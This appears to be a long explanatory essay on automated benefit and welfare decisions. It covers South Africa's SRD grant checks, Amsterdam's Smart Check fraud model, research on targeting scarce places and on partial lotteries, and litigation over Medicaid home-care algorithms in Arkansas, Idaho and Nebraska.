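Robodebt and the Dutch tax authority took back money that people had already received, while the dispute in South Africa is mainly about people who never received any. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to working-age adults with an income of no more than R624. The government introduced it during the Covid-19 pandemic and has kept extending it.

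People must apply online. The South African Social Security Agency then checks each applicant against government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and asks banks how much money has gone into the applicant's account that month. If the total is above R624, the agency refuses the applicant, whatever the money was for. Someone with no income will fail this test if her neighbours send her R700 to buy groceries for them. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) gives temporary loans as another example of money that is counted but isn't income.

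Both checks use a proxy for hardship. One treats a bank deposit as income, and the other treats a database entry as a current job or other support. The databases are often out of date, so a person who lost a job last year can still appear to have one. The agency described the bank check in its own reports as a blunt instrument.

A 2021 study by SALDRU, a South African research unit, estimated that the system wrongly rejected about 35 per cent of eligible applicants, or 4.5 million out of 13 million people. The study based this estimate on the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs, not on a review of individual cases, and it predates the current rules. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the organisations challenging the system have since cited a database error rate of 33 per cent and an appeal rejection rate of 99 per cent.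 The second figure is a poor guide to how many refusals were correct, because the rules barred people from submitting new evidence when they appealed.

The number of people approved fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when new regulations took effect. Automation was not the only reason, because the same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350. The government raised the limit again after another legal challenge.

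Wrongful refusals also affected the budget. In March 2023, 14 million people applied and the agency approved 8.3 million. The Treasury had set aside R44 billion for the grant but reduced this to R36 billion for 2023–24 because fewer people were receiving it. If the checks turn away eligible people, the agency spends less than planned, which then looks like evidence that fewer people need help. The Treasury later argued in court that the grant had never exceeded its budget.

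The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, took the government to the High Court in Pretoria. In January 2025, the judge ruled largely in their favour (Twala, 2025, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*). He accepted that public benefits need safeguards against fraud and error, but concluded that the government was using the checks to keep eligible people out "in order to save money". The government had budgeted for only 10.5 million people, although it estimated that 18.3 million were eligible.

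He struck down the regulations that authorised the bank and database checks, and the rule that people could apply only online. He also ruled that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments, which excludes one-off gifts. The government can still ask applicants how much money they received, but it cannot treat all of it as income. The order required the government to plan increases in the grant and the income limit, and to fix delays in paying people it had already approved. The order did not provide back payments for people wrongly refused.

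The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, its lawyers argued that replacing the automated process with human checks would cause "administrative paralysis", because about 15 million people are on the system. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the Treasury put the cost of expanding the grant at up to R139 billion a year. The applicants' lawyer replied that this was the maximum, and that his clients wanted much smaller increases. He also argued that a government that needs to limit the number of recipients should openly change the eligibility rules.

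This last argument is persuasive even to someone who accepts the Treasury's account of the public finances. If there is money for only 10 million people, a lower income limit would at least direct it to the poorest, and voters could see what the government had chosen. Database errors limit spending by accident, and can exclude a destitute person while admitting someone slightly better off.

The Supreme Court of Appeal had not given its judgment by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About 8 million people were receiving the SRD grant, which the government has extended to March 2028. The decision on a permanent replacement has been delayed until the court rules.

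### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a system that would treat wrongful investigations as a harm. When someone in the city applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home without warning. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 officials began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to take over the first screening.

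Amsterdam wanted its welfare fraud algorithm to lead to fewer investigations, with a higher share ending in rejection. It also wanted the algorithm to avoid bias and do better than its caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes an independent analysis of the system. The city made this analysis possible by giving journalists its code and running tests on its data for them.

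The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that lets staff see how much each input contributes to a score. It used 15 inputs, such as past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. They left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was worth investigating, which the city admitted was partly a matter of opinion. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

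To test for bias, the city had to decide which errors to compare. The table shows results for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

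The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but harder on Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag against a Dutch person was more likely to be wrong. These figures imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications in the data were worth investigating, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch ones. When groups differ in this way, an imperfect model generally cannot make all four measures equal across the groups.

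The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. In a test on recent applications, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The developers then changed how much weight past cases had in training. Among applications worth investigating, for example, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality. This removed most of the difference between the two groups, but the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, grew.

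The city consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all approved the project. The Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, persuaded the developers to drop some inputs, including age, but still wanted the project stopped. It argued in March 2022 that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, about 36 per cent of flags from the test in the earlier example would be correct. The comparison is rough because Smart Check also screened for serious errors that were not fraud, but the council was right to worry about the low fraud rate.

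The city went ahead with a pilot in mid-2023 and ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, although its main purpose was to flag fewer, and it was hardly any better at finding applications worth investigating. It probably flagged more people because over half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher cutoff could have solved this particular problem.

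The bias had reversed, which was harder to explain. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people, and women 22 per cent more often than men. Part of this may have been chance. If the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men and the model wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of them, a 22 per cent difference would be only 16 people. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in nearly one pilot in five.

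Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing. But the city could not confidently rule out discrimination by the model, and Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a system with so much bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

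Ending the pilot prevented further harm from the model, but the city went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions were also biased. The city's own analysis had found them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use. The entry still includes the claim that the model judges applications better than staff do, which the pilot's results did not support.

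### The case for automated checks

Fraud and overpayment take money from a limited budget, and an agency that checks nobody would probably lose more to both. In the opening example, doing nothing would cost 1,000,000 in fraudulent claims. Selecting whom to check can also spare honest people an intrusive search. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every welfare applicant at home, which treated everyone equally but subjected thousands to such a search.

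Human selection also has a poor record. In 1984 a Dutch welfare office cut off a single mother's benefits because a neighbour who worked there had secretly noted a male friend's visits. She won in court. Responding to Amsterdam's decision, Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits algorithms, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said that going back to caseworkers was also a decision and had its own biases.

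An algorithm should be compared with the process it would replace, but an automated error can spread much further than an official's. A caseworker with a mistaken idea about part-time earnings affects her own cases, and a colleague may correct her. Robodebt applied one mistaken assumption to hundreds of thousands of people. In South Africa, the same rule about bank deposits applies to every applicant every month.

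A test with fewer false flags could keep the benefits of checking while doing less harm. If the test in the example wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest claims instead of 5, it would produce 990 false flags. Even after counting 200 of harm for each, the net gain would be 607,500, the same as the original test appeared to make when harm was left out.

An agency can also reduce the harm from each false flag by continuing to pay people while it checks, looking at employers' records before contacting anyone, and demanding money only when it has evidence for the period in question. If this cuts the harm from 200 to 20, the original test produces a net gain of 508,500, before counting the cost of the extra care. With averaging, this would have meant treating a high annual income as a reason to look at payslips, never as proof of a debt. The Social Security Agency could similarly ask about a deposit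 before refusing someone.

To make such choices, an agency needs to know how many honest people it has flagged or refused. It can't learn this from recoveries and successful appeals alone, because many people give up without appealing. The agency could thoroughly investigate a random sample of its refusals and debts, at its own expense, and report the wrongful ones alongside its savings. It would also have to look for people it has never considered. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a system would use much the same data as Smart Check, but it would increase spending whenever it succeeded.

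## What accurate ranking can and cannot do when places are scarce

The care-management software, the liver score and the fraud checks all had objectives that left out something important. Suppose instead that an agency has chosen a sound target, such as preventing evictions, and predicts which tenants are likely to lose their homes. With better predictions, it will give places to tenants at greater risk, but this may do little good if the help doesn't work for them or if there are very few places.

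### Highest risk and greatest benefit

Suppose a programme that pays off rent arrears has one place and two applicants. Ana has lost her job and will soon fall behind again. Ben missed two payments while he was ill.

| | Chance of eviction without help | Chance of eviction with help | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Ben | 40% | 5% | 35 points |

A perfectly accurate ranking by risk gives the place to Ana. Over 100 pairs like this one, helping the higher-risk person each time prevents 10 evictions, whereas helping the lower-risk person would prevent 35. Better risk predictions would not change this, because the predictions are already right. The agency might still prefer Ana because she is worse off, but it would have to value preventing her eviction more than 3.5 times as highly as preventing Ben's.

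Agencies usually predict risk because it is easier than estimating how much someone would benefit from help. Old records show what happened to people who got no help, but estimating benefit requires comparing similar people who did and did not get it, ideally in a randomised trial. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, used five such trials to test whether risk is a good guide to benefit. The trials covered grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches, and liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery.

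In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to benefit somewhat more on average, but very little of the evidence was statistically significant. There was no visible relationship between risk and benefit in the job-training trial. Predicting benefit directly was also hard, and the Tennessee data were the only case where it clearly produced better selections than predicting risk.

Sharma and Wilder then simulated a much better model by letting it use people's actual outcomes, and selecting by benefit did better in all five trials. This probably overstates the gain, because the treatment would appear to have helped people who just happened to do well. They also calculated how strongly a policymaker would have to favour high-risk people to prefer selecting by risk. Where selecting by benefit worked at all, the policymaker would typically have to give a person at the 75th percentile of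 risk at least about 4.5 times the weight of a person at the 25th.

For some kinds of help, focusing on the people at highest risk is a mistake. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed an experiment that encouraged more than 53,000 college students to renew their financial aid early. Targeting the students least likely to renew was counterproductive, and targeting those with a middling chance of renewing worked best. A likely reason is that some students would have renewed anyway, while others needed more than a reminder. In one year, nudging everyone raised early filing by 6.4 percentage points, from 37 per cent. Nudging only the half chosen by the best method would have achieved about three quarters of that gain.

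Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) studied a charity's cash transfers in Kenya in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*. They similarly found that choosing recipients only by how poor they were was unattractive unless the planner had extremely redistributive preferences.

In all these comparisons, the better policy is the one with better results. But an agency may believe that it owes help to the worst-off first, even if others would gain more, and in that case it is reasonable to predict risk.

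### More places or better predictions

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, start from that aim. They measure an agency's success by the share of the neediest people it reaches:

*V* = P(predicted need in the top *α* | actual need in the top *β*)

Here *α* is capacity and *β* is the size of the group the agency wants to reach, both as shares of the population. The prediction-access ratio is the gain in *V* from extra capacity divided by the gain from better prediction. If extra capacity costs three times as much as better prediction, for example, it is worth choosing only when the ratio is above three.

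Suppose the agency wants to reach the neediest fifth of people and has places for a fifth. Its model explains 25 per cent of the variation in need, and both need and the model's errors follow the normal distribution. Their formula then gives these results:

| | Capacity | Variation explained | Share of the neediest fifth reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 25% | 43.6% |
| Better prediction | 20% | 45% | 54.4% |
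| More capacity | 40% | 25% | 69.0% |

The ratio is about 2.4, so the extra places are better value unless they cost more than 2.4 times as much as the better model. They might well cost more than that, since adding them doubles the size of the programme.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that small improvements in prediction are most valuable when the model explains almost nothing, or when it is nearly perfect and there are just enough places for everyone in need. For models that explain 15 to 85 per cent of the variation, a small increase in capacity helps at least as much as an equal increase in the variation explained. This result assumes that there are no more places than people in need, and that those people make up 3 to 50 per cent of the population. Capacity matters most when it is very scarce. If 20 per cent of people are in need and there are places for 1 per cent, even a programme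 with perfect prediction can reach only one in twenty of those in need.

One test used German labour-market records covering 274,515 jobseekers. A model trained on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011 predicted how long people who lost their jobs in 2015 would be out of work. It explained 15 per cent of the variation in the length of unemployment, which is typical of predictions about people's lives. About 15 per cent of spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. If an employment office could see only a quarter of jobseekers and used the model to choose them, it would reach 56 per cent of these long-term cases. To reach 75 per cent, it would have to see about 40 per cent of all jobseekers.

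A four-level decision tree, which fits on one sheet of paper, found 1 to 8 per cent fewer cases than the complex model. An office could make up the difference by seeing a few more people, and its caseworkers could explain the rule to anyone who asked.

The measure *V* favours capacity because it doesn't penalise giving a place to someone who doesn't need it. That omission is reasonable when the place is an interview with a caseworker, but not when it is a donated liver.

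The answer also depends on the objective. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) simulated a cash-transfer programme using survey data from 4,694 Ethiopian households. The programme could spend its budget on $100 transfers or on $13 surveys to find out who was poor. When the objective was to reach as many poor households as possible, extra transfers did far more good than extra surveys but cost about eight times as much, and the best plan expanded both.

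Under a second objective, common in development economics, a small transfer does eight times as much good for a household with half the consumption. With this objective, it became best to spend much of the initial budget on surveys. Both objectives favour the poor, but the second also rewards distinguishing the poorest households from those just below the poverty line.

An agency can also help everyone in the worst-off areas without making individual predictions. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) finds that this is more efficient when budgets are small, data is expensive, inequality is high and individual welfare is hard to predict. But *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025), a study of eviction prevention, finds that individual targeting reached more risky properties than canvassing whole areas, even where segregation was high.

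### Waiting for better data

Collecting more data usually takes time, and the people most in need may not be able to wait. Suppose half the tenants registered with an agency have a 30 per cent chance of eviction each month and the other half have a 2 per cent chance. After six months of data collection, about 89 of every 100 low-risk tenants still have their homes, but only 12 of every 100 high-risk tenants do.

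Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025) analyse this problem mathematically in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*. In their model, the agency learns something each month about everyone who remains, so its estimate for each person improves. But the people at highest risk, who are easiest to identify, leave first. The ranking of those who remain can therefore get worse even as the individual predictions get better. Each new observation helps less than the last, and the damage from losing high-risk people is greater when risk varies more.

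In the model, waiting beyond a certain point cannot increase the total benefit. That point comes earlier when risks are more unequal or the budget is larger. The model follows a single group of people whose risks stay constant, so it leaves out one advantage of waiting, which is that some people's circumstances improve and they no longer need a place.

### Why accuracy can widen gaps between groups

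Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, argue that when places are scarce, more accurate ranking widens the relative gap between groups. In their model, each person has a level of need *Z*, and average need is higher in group A than in group B by Δ standard deviations. The agency sees only a score:

*Y* = *ρZ* + √(1 − *ρ*²) × noise

The ranking fidelity *ρ* runs from 0 for a random ranking to 1 for a perfect one. The agency serves everyone who scores above a cutoff *t*. The disparity *D* is a group A member's chance of getting a place divided by a group B member's.

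For a distant cutoff, a group's chance of exceeding it is roughly proportional to exp(−*d*²/2), where *d* is the distance from the group's average score to the cutoff. When one group's chance is divided by the other's, the *t*² terms cancel, and the part that still depends on *t* is

*D* ∝ exp(*t* × *ρ* × Δ)

With *t* = 2 and Δ = 0.5, raising *ρ* from 0.5 to 0.9 raises this factor from 1.65 to 2.46. The factor is proportional to the disparity only when the cutoff is very high, but it approximates the disparity fairly well here. If group B's average need is zero, the exact disparities are 1.76 and 2.66.

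If the number of places is fixed and the groups are the same size, the cutoff must rise to about 2.13 as the ranking improves, and the disparity reaches 2.80. The chance of getting a place rises from 4.0 to 4.6 per cent for a member of group A and falls from 2.3 to 1.7 per cent for a member of group B.

Moon and colleagues warn that the group with lower scores could be almost totally excluded. That would take extreme scarcity or a much larger gap in need, because *t* rises slowly as places disappear. With *ρ* at 0.9 and Δ at 0.5, cutting places from one per 100 people to one per 1,000 raises the factor only from about 2.8 to 4.0.

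They tested the pattern on two sets of records. The first covered 583 families involved with a Toronto child welfare agency. A language model classified 37,201 case notes by whether they recorded progress towards the family's goals, and a family's risk score was the share of its notes that recorded no progress. The second covered 135,482 US breast cancer patients. A model that did not use race predicted death from the disease within five years. The table shows the percentage of each group selected at different capacities.

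| Capacity | Inner Toronto | Outer Toronto | Ratio | Black patients | White patients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97.0 | 93.9 | 1.0 | 96.8 | 94.8 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 32.6 | 21.5 | 1.5 | 37.3 | 23.3 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 9.1 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

In both cases the ratio rose as places became scarcer, and adding random noise to the scores reduced it. The Toronto figures for 5 per cent capacity are based on only about 29 families. The choice of measure also matters. In the cancer data, the ratio grew as capacity fell from 45 per cent of patients to 5 per cent, but the difference in percentage points shrank from 15.6 to 4.3.

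### When a gap reflects real need

A supporter of targeting could reply that targeting is meant to produce a gap like this, and the cancer data support that reply. Within five years, 10.7 per cent of the Black patients had died of breast cancer, compared with 5.5 per cent of the white patients. Black patients were therefore about twice as likely to die of it, and at 5 per cent capacity they were also about twice as likely to be selected. Adding noise would have narrowed the gap by taking places from patients in greater danger.

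Noise in the ranking generally causes a large drop in the average need of those served. If need is normally distributed and there are places for 3 per cent of the population, increasing the correlation *ρ* between score and need from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the average need of those served from 1.1 to 2.0 standard deviations above the mean.

In Toronto it is harder to know whether the gap reflects need. The score depends on what caseworkers write down, and teams in different parts of the city may take notes differently. If part of the gap comes from a target mismatch, as it did when hospitals ranked patients by cost, a more accurate ranking will widen a disparity unrelated to need. An agency has to check the gap against an independent measure of need before it can defend the disparity as good targeting.

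Moon and colleagues point out that their result applies equally to burdens. If an agency used the score to decide whom to investigate instead of whom to help, the group with higher scores would get most of the investigations. They recommend that agencies report the disparity at several levels of capacity, to show how a budget cut would change it. If the disparity grows sharply as capacity falls, an agency could add places, or it could group people with similar scores and choose among them by lottery.

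### Partly random allocation

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, make a broader case for lotteries, drawing on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can have a claim to a scarce good because they need it, deserve it or are well qualified for it. The claim does not disappear when someone else has a stronger one.
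2. If two people have equal claims to one place, simply giving it to one of them is unfair to the other. A lottery at least gives both a chance.
3. If equal claims call for equal chances, a slightly weaker claim should not mean no chance at all. Chances should therefore rise with the strength of the claim.
4. Predictions of how strong a claim is are uncertain, and equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. A strict ranking treats small, unreliable differences as decisive.
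5. When many organisations use similar scores, or one refusal makes the next more likely, a strict ranking can shut the same people out everywhere.

If three programmes each have places for a quarter of applicants and use the same ranking, they all accept the same quarter, and the other three quarters get nothing. If each programme held its own lottery instead, 42 per cent of applicants (0.75³) would get nothing.

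The third premise is the most doubtful. Jain and colleagues discuss an objection from the philosopher Brad Hooker, who argues that if one patient has a 99 per cent chance of surviving with a kidney and another has a 1 per cent chance, it would be very unfair for the second to win it in a weighted lottery. They therefore propose a partial lottery, in which people with the strongest claims get places outright, those with the weakest get none, and only those near the cutoff enter the lottery.

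One study tested a partial lottery on Swiss unemployment records, with places for 25 per cent of people. When the places went to those with the highest predicted risk, 63.3 per cent of those selected stayed unemployed for at least a year, compared with 44 per cent of everyone in the data. In the partial lottery, the 12.5 per cent at highest risk received half the places, and the next 25 per cent entered a draw for the rest. This lowered the share of places going to people who stayed unemployed for at least a year by only 0.8 per cent.

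In another version, the model was retrained 11 times on different samples of the data. People selected by every retrained model got a place, and those selected by only some entered a lottery. With one type of model, the lottery allocated 32 per cent of the places and lowered the success rate by 0.2 per cent.

The most serious objection to random allocation is that even a small loss falls on people with stronger claims. A patient who loses a draw for a liver and dies gains little from having had a chance. Fumagalli (2021) reviews the arguments for allocating life-saving resources at random and concludes that they justify it in fewer cases than supporters think. He argues that decision-makers should typically give such resources directly to those with the strongest claims.

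Jain and colleagues reply that the apparent loss from using a lottery may be illusory, because the predictions are so uncertain. But the Swiss losses were real, though small, because they measured them in recorded outcomes. The case for a lottery is therefore strongest where the evidence cannot distinguish between applicants, and weaker where it can and a mistake could be fatal. Jain and colleagues also exclude criminal trials, because a defendant's guilt does not depend on how she compares with others.

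If a small change in score can move someone into or out of the lottery pool, the lottery has only moved the arbitrary cutoff. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) gives an example in which two research proposals share a lottery for one grant, each with a chance of one half. If another proposal's score rises slightly, it joins the pool and each proposal's chance becomes one third. The paper proposes a lottery in which chances change gradually with the scores.

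*Improving on a Lottery* (2025) also notes that an agency that keeps using lotteries can keep learning about the effects of what it provides. If the rent programme drew lots among applicants near its cutoff, it could compare the winners with the losers and estimate how much the money helped people like Ben. But Ana would get a place outright, so to find out how little the programme does for people like her, the agency would also have to put some of its highest-risk applicants into the draw.

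## Why harmful objectives go unnoticed: secrecy, complexity and missing knowledge

An agency can learn what its programme achieves by running a lottery near the cutoff, but only if somebody can see the results and understand how the decisions were made. Often nobody can, and a harmful objective can then stay in place for years. The best-documented examples come from home care in the United States, where about 3 million elderly and disabled people receive care at home. Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for much of it. Many states use algorithms designed by private contractors to decide who gets this care, according to WBUR's *States use algorithms to determine who gets at-home care through Medicaid* (2025).

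### Four sources of opacity

In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems that classify and rank people. A company or government may keep its method secret. The people affected may lack the technical knowledge to read a method that is public. Or a machine-learned model may work in a way, and on a scale, that no person can follow.

Secrecy, complexity and missing knowledge call for different remedies. A court can end secrecy by ordering an agency to publish its formula, but this does little for someone who can't read the formula. She needs an expert's help, and for some machine-learned models even that is not enough.

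The home-care cases add a fourth source, which is an institution that no longer understands its own system. An agency may buy software from a contractor who adapted it from a researcher's design, and the staff who chose the settings may leave. Nobody in charge can then explain a decision, even if the method is simple enough for an expert to work through on paper. In one respect this is worse than secrecy, because an agency that keeps its formula secret can still check it. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) cites an example from Colorado, where programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system in the mid-2000s. Some pregnant women were denied Medicaid as a result.

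### How Arkansas replaced its nurses' judgment

The ARChoices programme in Arkansas pays for carers to help about 8,000 people with tasks such as bathing, eating and using the toilet, so that they can stay out of nursing homes. Until the end of 2015, a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of help to allow, up to 56 a week for younger disabled adults. From January 2016 the nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but a formula set the hours. It worked in three steps, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a briefing by the organisation that took the state to court, and Lecher's article:

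1. The nurse scored each answer. For everyday tasks, the scale ran from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent).
2. Software took about 60 of the items and followed a flowchart to place the person in one of 23 groups.
3. Everyone in a group received the same number of hours.

The flowchart came from interRAI, an international network of health researchers, and grew out of work that Brant Fries of the University of Michigan began in the 1980s for nursing homes. The flowchart set only the proportions between groups, so that one might get two or three times as much care as another. The state decided how many hours each group received, and it admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those numbers.

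For some people, scoring a 3 (limited assistance) instead of a 4 (extensive assistance) on one of a few items meant losing dozens of hours a month. For example, if that one point moved someone into a group that gets 10 fewer hours a week, they would lose about 43 hours a month.

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. When the state's Department of Human Services reviewed the programme in May 2016, it found that 47 per cent of participants, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Officials said many others had gained hours, but they gave no figures for the size of the gains or losses.

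Seven people who later sued had lost an average of 43 per cent of their care. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven Individuals With Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight* (2017), the plaintiffs had to sit in their own waste, go without meals and risk falls. All had been receiving at least 40 hours of care a week, so they were not typical participants, but they were among the people who most needed help.

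Officials defended the change by saying that the old system was open to favouritism and arbitrary decisions, although recipients replied that there was no evidence of this. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* adds that the federal government had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an "objective tool".

### What the lawsuits uncovered

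Recipients knew immediately that they had lost hours, but not why. Nurses told them, "It's not me; it's the computer," according to Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the case. He learned that there was an algorithm only after filing a federal lawsuit in 2016.

One of the plaintiffs was Ethel Jacobs, a bedridden woman of 90 with advanced dementia and a feeding tube. The state had cut her care from 46 hours a week to 35. During the trial that October, De Liban asked Fries to work out from Jacobs's assessment which group she belonged in. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation, an error the department had not noticed while defending the cut.

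It also emerged that the software vendor had used a version of the formula that did not account for diabetes. Fries later estimated that this had reduced care for about 19 per cent of beneficiaries. The vendor had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which affected hundreds of people and reduced the hours of most of them.

The vendor's president accepted that the cerebral palsy problem was an error. Fries did not think the diabetes omission was an error, because New York used the same version and the choice between the two versions was marginal. But in his own report, he called the other version a slightly better match for Arkansas. Nobody at the department seems to have deliberately chosen between them.

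Some of the inputs were misleading too. The amputee in the opening section, whose assessor recorded no foot problems, was an Arkansas recipient. De Liban also argued that catching pneumonia could reduce a person's hours by moving her into a different group, but Fries denied this.

A recipient therefore could not tell whether her hours had fallen because of the flowchart, the number of hours the state assigned to her group, faulty software or a wrong answer on the form. The director of the responsible division and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm, could not explain it and knew of nobody in the department who could.

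The formula fits on 16 to 20 printed pages, and its designer could apply it to Jacobs during a trial. Some people could therefore understand it, but they did not work for the agency that used it.

Appeals did not make up for this. At one point before the ruling, 196 people had appealed and nine had won. Most of the nine were Legal Aid clients who won on procedural grounds. An appellant could show that a nurse had written down the wrong answer, but had no way to discover that the software mishandled her diagnosis. When officials learned of the cerebral palsy error, some suggested in internal emails that people who had not appealed had waived their right to challenge it. One eventually replied that compensating them "feels like the right thing to do".

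### Two rulings and a second algorithm

In the federal case, Judge D. Price Marshall ruled in 2016 that the state had not given Jacobs adequate notice of why it was cutting her care. Notices had to refer to the person's assessment and group, and to the algorithm. Brown, Richardson and colleagues report in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* that notices did not have to explain in general how the algorithm worked. The state began listing the answers that had changed since the previous year, but kept the formula. Dobbs got her hours back after the ruling, then lost them again once the state rewrote its notices.

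The seven plaintiffs sued in a state court in January 2017. They argued that the department had adopted the formula without properly telling the public. The court temporarily barred the department from cutting their hours. The state's Supreme Court upheld that order, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. On 14 May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the formula for anyone until it had adopted the formula properly.

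Four days later, the state issued an emergency rule that allowed it to keep using the formula. A court soon blocked that rule as well, and Arkansas stopped using the formula after 2018. Both rulings were about notice, and neither judge decided whether the formula measured people's care needs well.

The state moved to a simpler algorithm in 2019. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the lawyers who had fought the first algorithm, reports that the new system found 30 per cent of participants ineligible for any care. Three of them appealed in time to be entitled to keep their care while they waited for a decision, but the department cut it anyway and left them without help for several months.

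In 2023 the department agreed to pay $460,000, including $120,000 to each of the three, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case*. The department also agreed to continue benefits automatically for anyone who appeals on time, to allow 35 days to appeal instead of 30, and to report the number of appeals to Legal Aid. These changes protect people during a dispute, but they do not make the assessments more accurate.

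### Idaho's trade secret

Idaho built its own spreadsheet to set annual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. After the state introduced a new formula in about 2011, some budgets fell by as much as 42 per cent. Officials refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued in 2012, and the state had to reveal the formula early in the proceedings. The case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, grew to cover more than 4,000 people.

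According to Brown and colleagues, the court found that the state had collected 3,512 participants' records but built the tool on only 733 of them, because it judged the rest incomplete or unreliable. Assessors copied data by hand from about 17 pages into worksheets, which made errors likely. The court also found that the state knew it needed to recalibrate the tool every year but did not, and had no process for checking whether the budgets met people's needs.

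In March 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill ruled that the tool was so unreliable that its results were arbitrary, and therefore unconstitutional. His ruling went further than those in Arkansas because it concerned the quality of the formula itself. The plaintiffs could hardly have made that case without seeing the spreadsheet and the data behind it. Winmill also recognised that disclosure was not enough for people with developmental disabilities, and ordered the state to make sure each participant had a suitable representative before it confirmed a cut.

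Secrecy became a problem again when the state wanted to replace its tool with an assessment whose publisher treated the user's manual as proprietary. In 2023 the court told Idaho to disclose the manual or find another assessment, according to Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023). Twenty other states and the District of Columbia were using the assessment Idaho wanted to use. ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed things up, and that the state has yet to introduce a fair replacement.

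### Nebraska's case-mix index

Nebraska began using interRAI assessments for people with developmental disabilities in July 2025. Software turns the answers into a case-mix index, which estimates how many resources a person will need compared with the average participant, who scores 1.0. The index determines the person's funding tier. The intermediate tier, for example, covers scores from 0.76 to 1.23.

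Nicholas Bessey's funding fell by 35 per cent under the new system, although his condition had not improved. His lawsuit, *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services*, alleges that the state did not explain the cut and relies on secret criteria that it never properly adopted, according to the National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*. De Liban's new organisation is among the groups supporting him.

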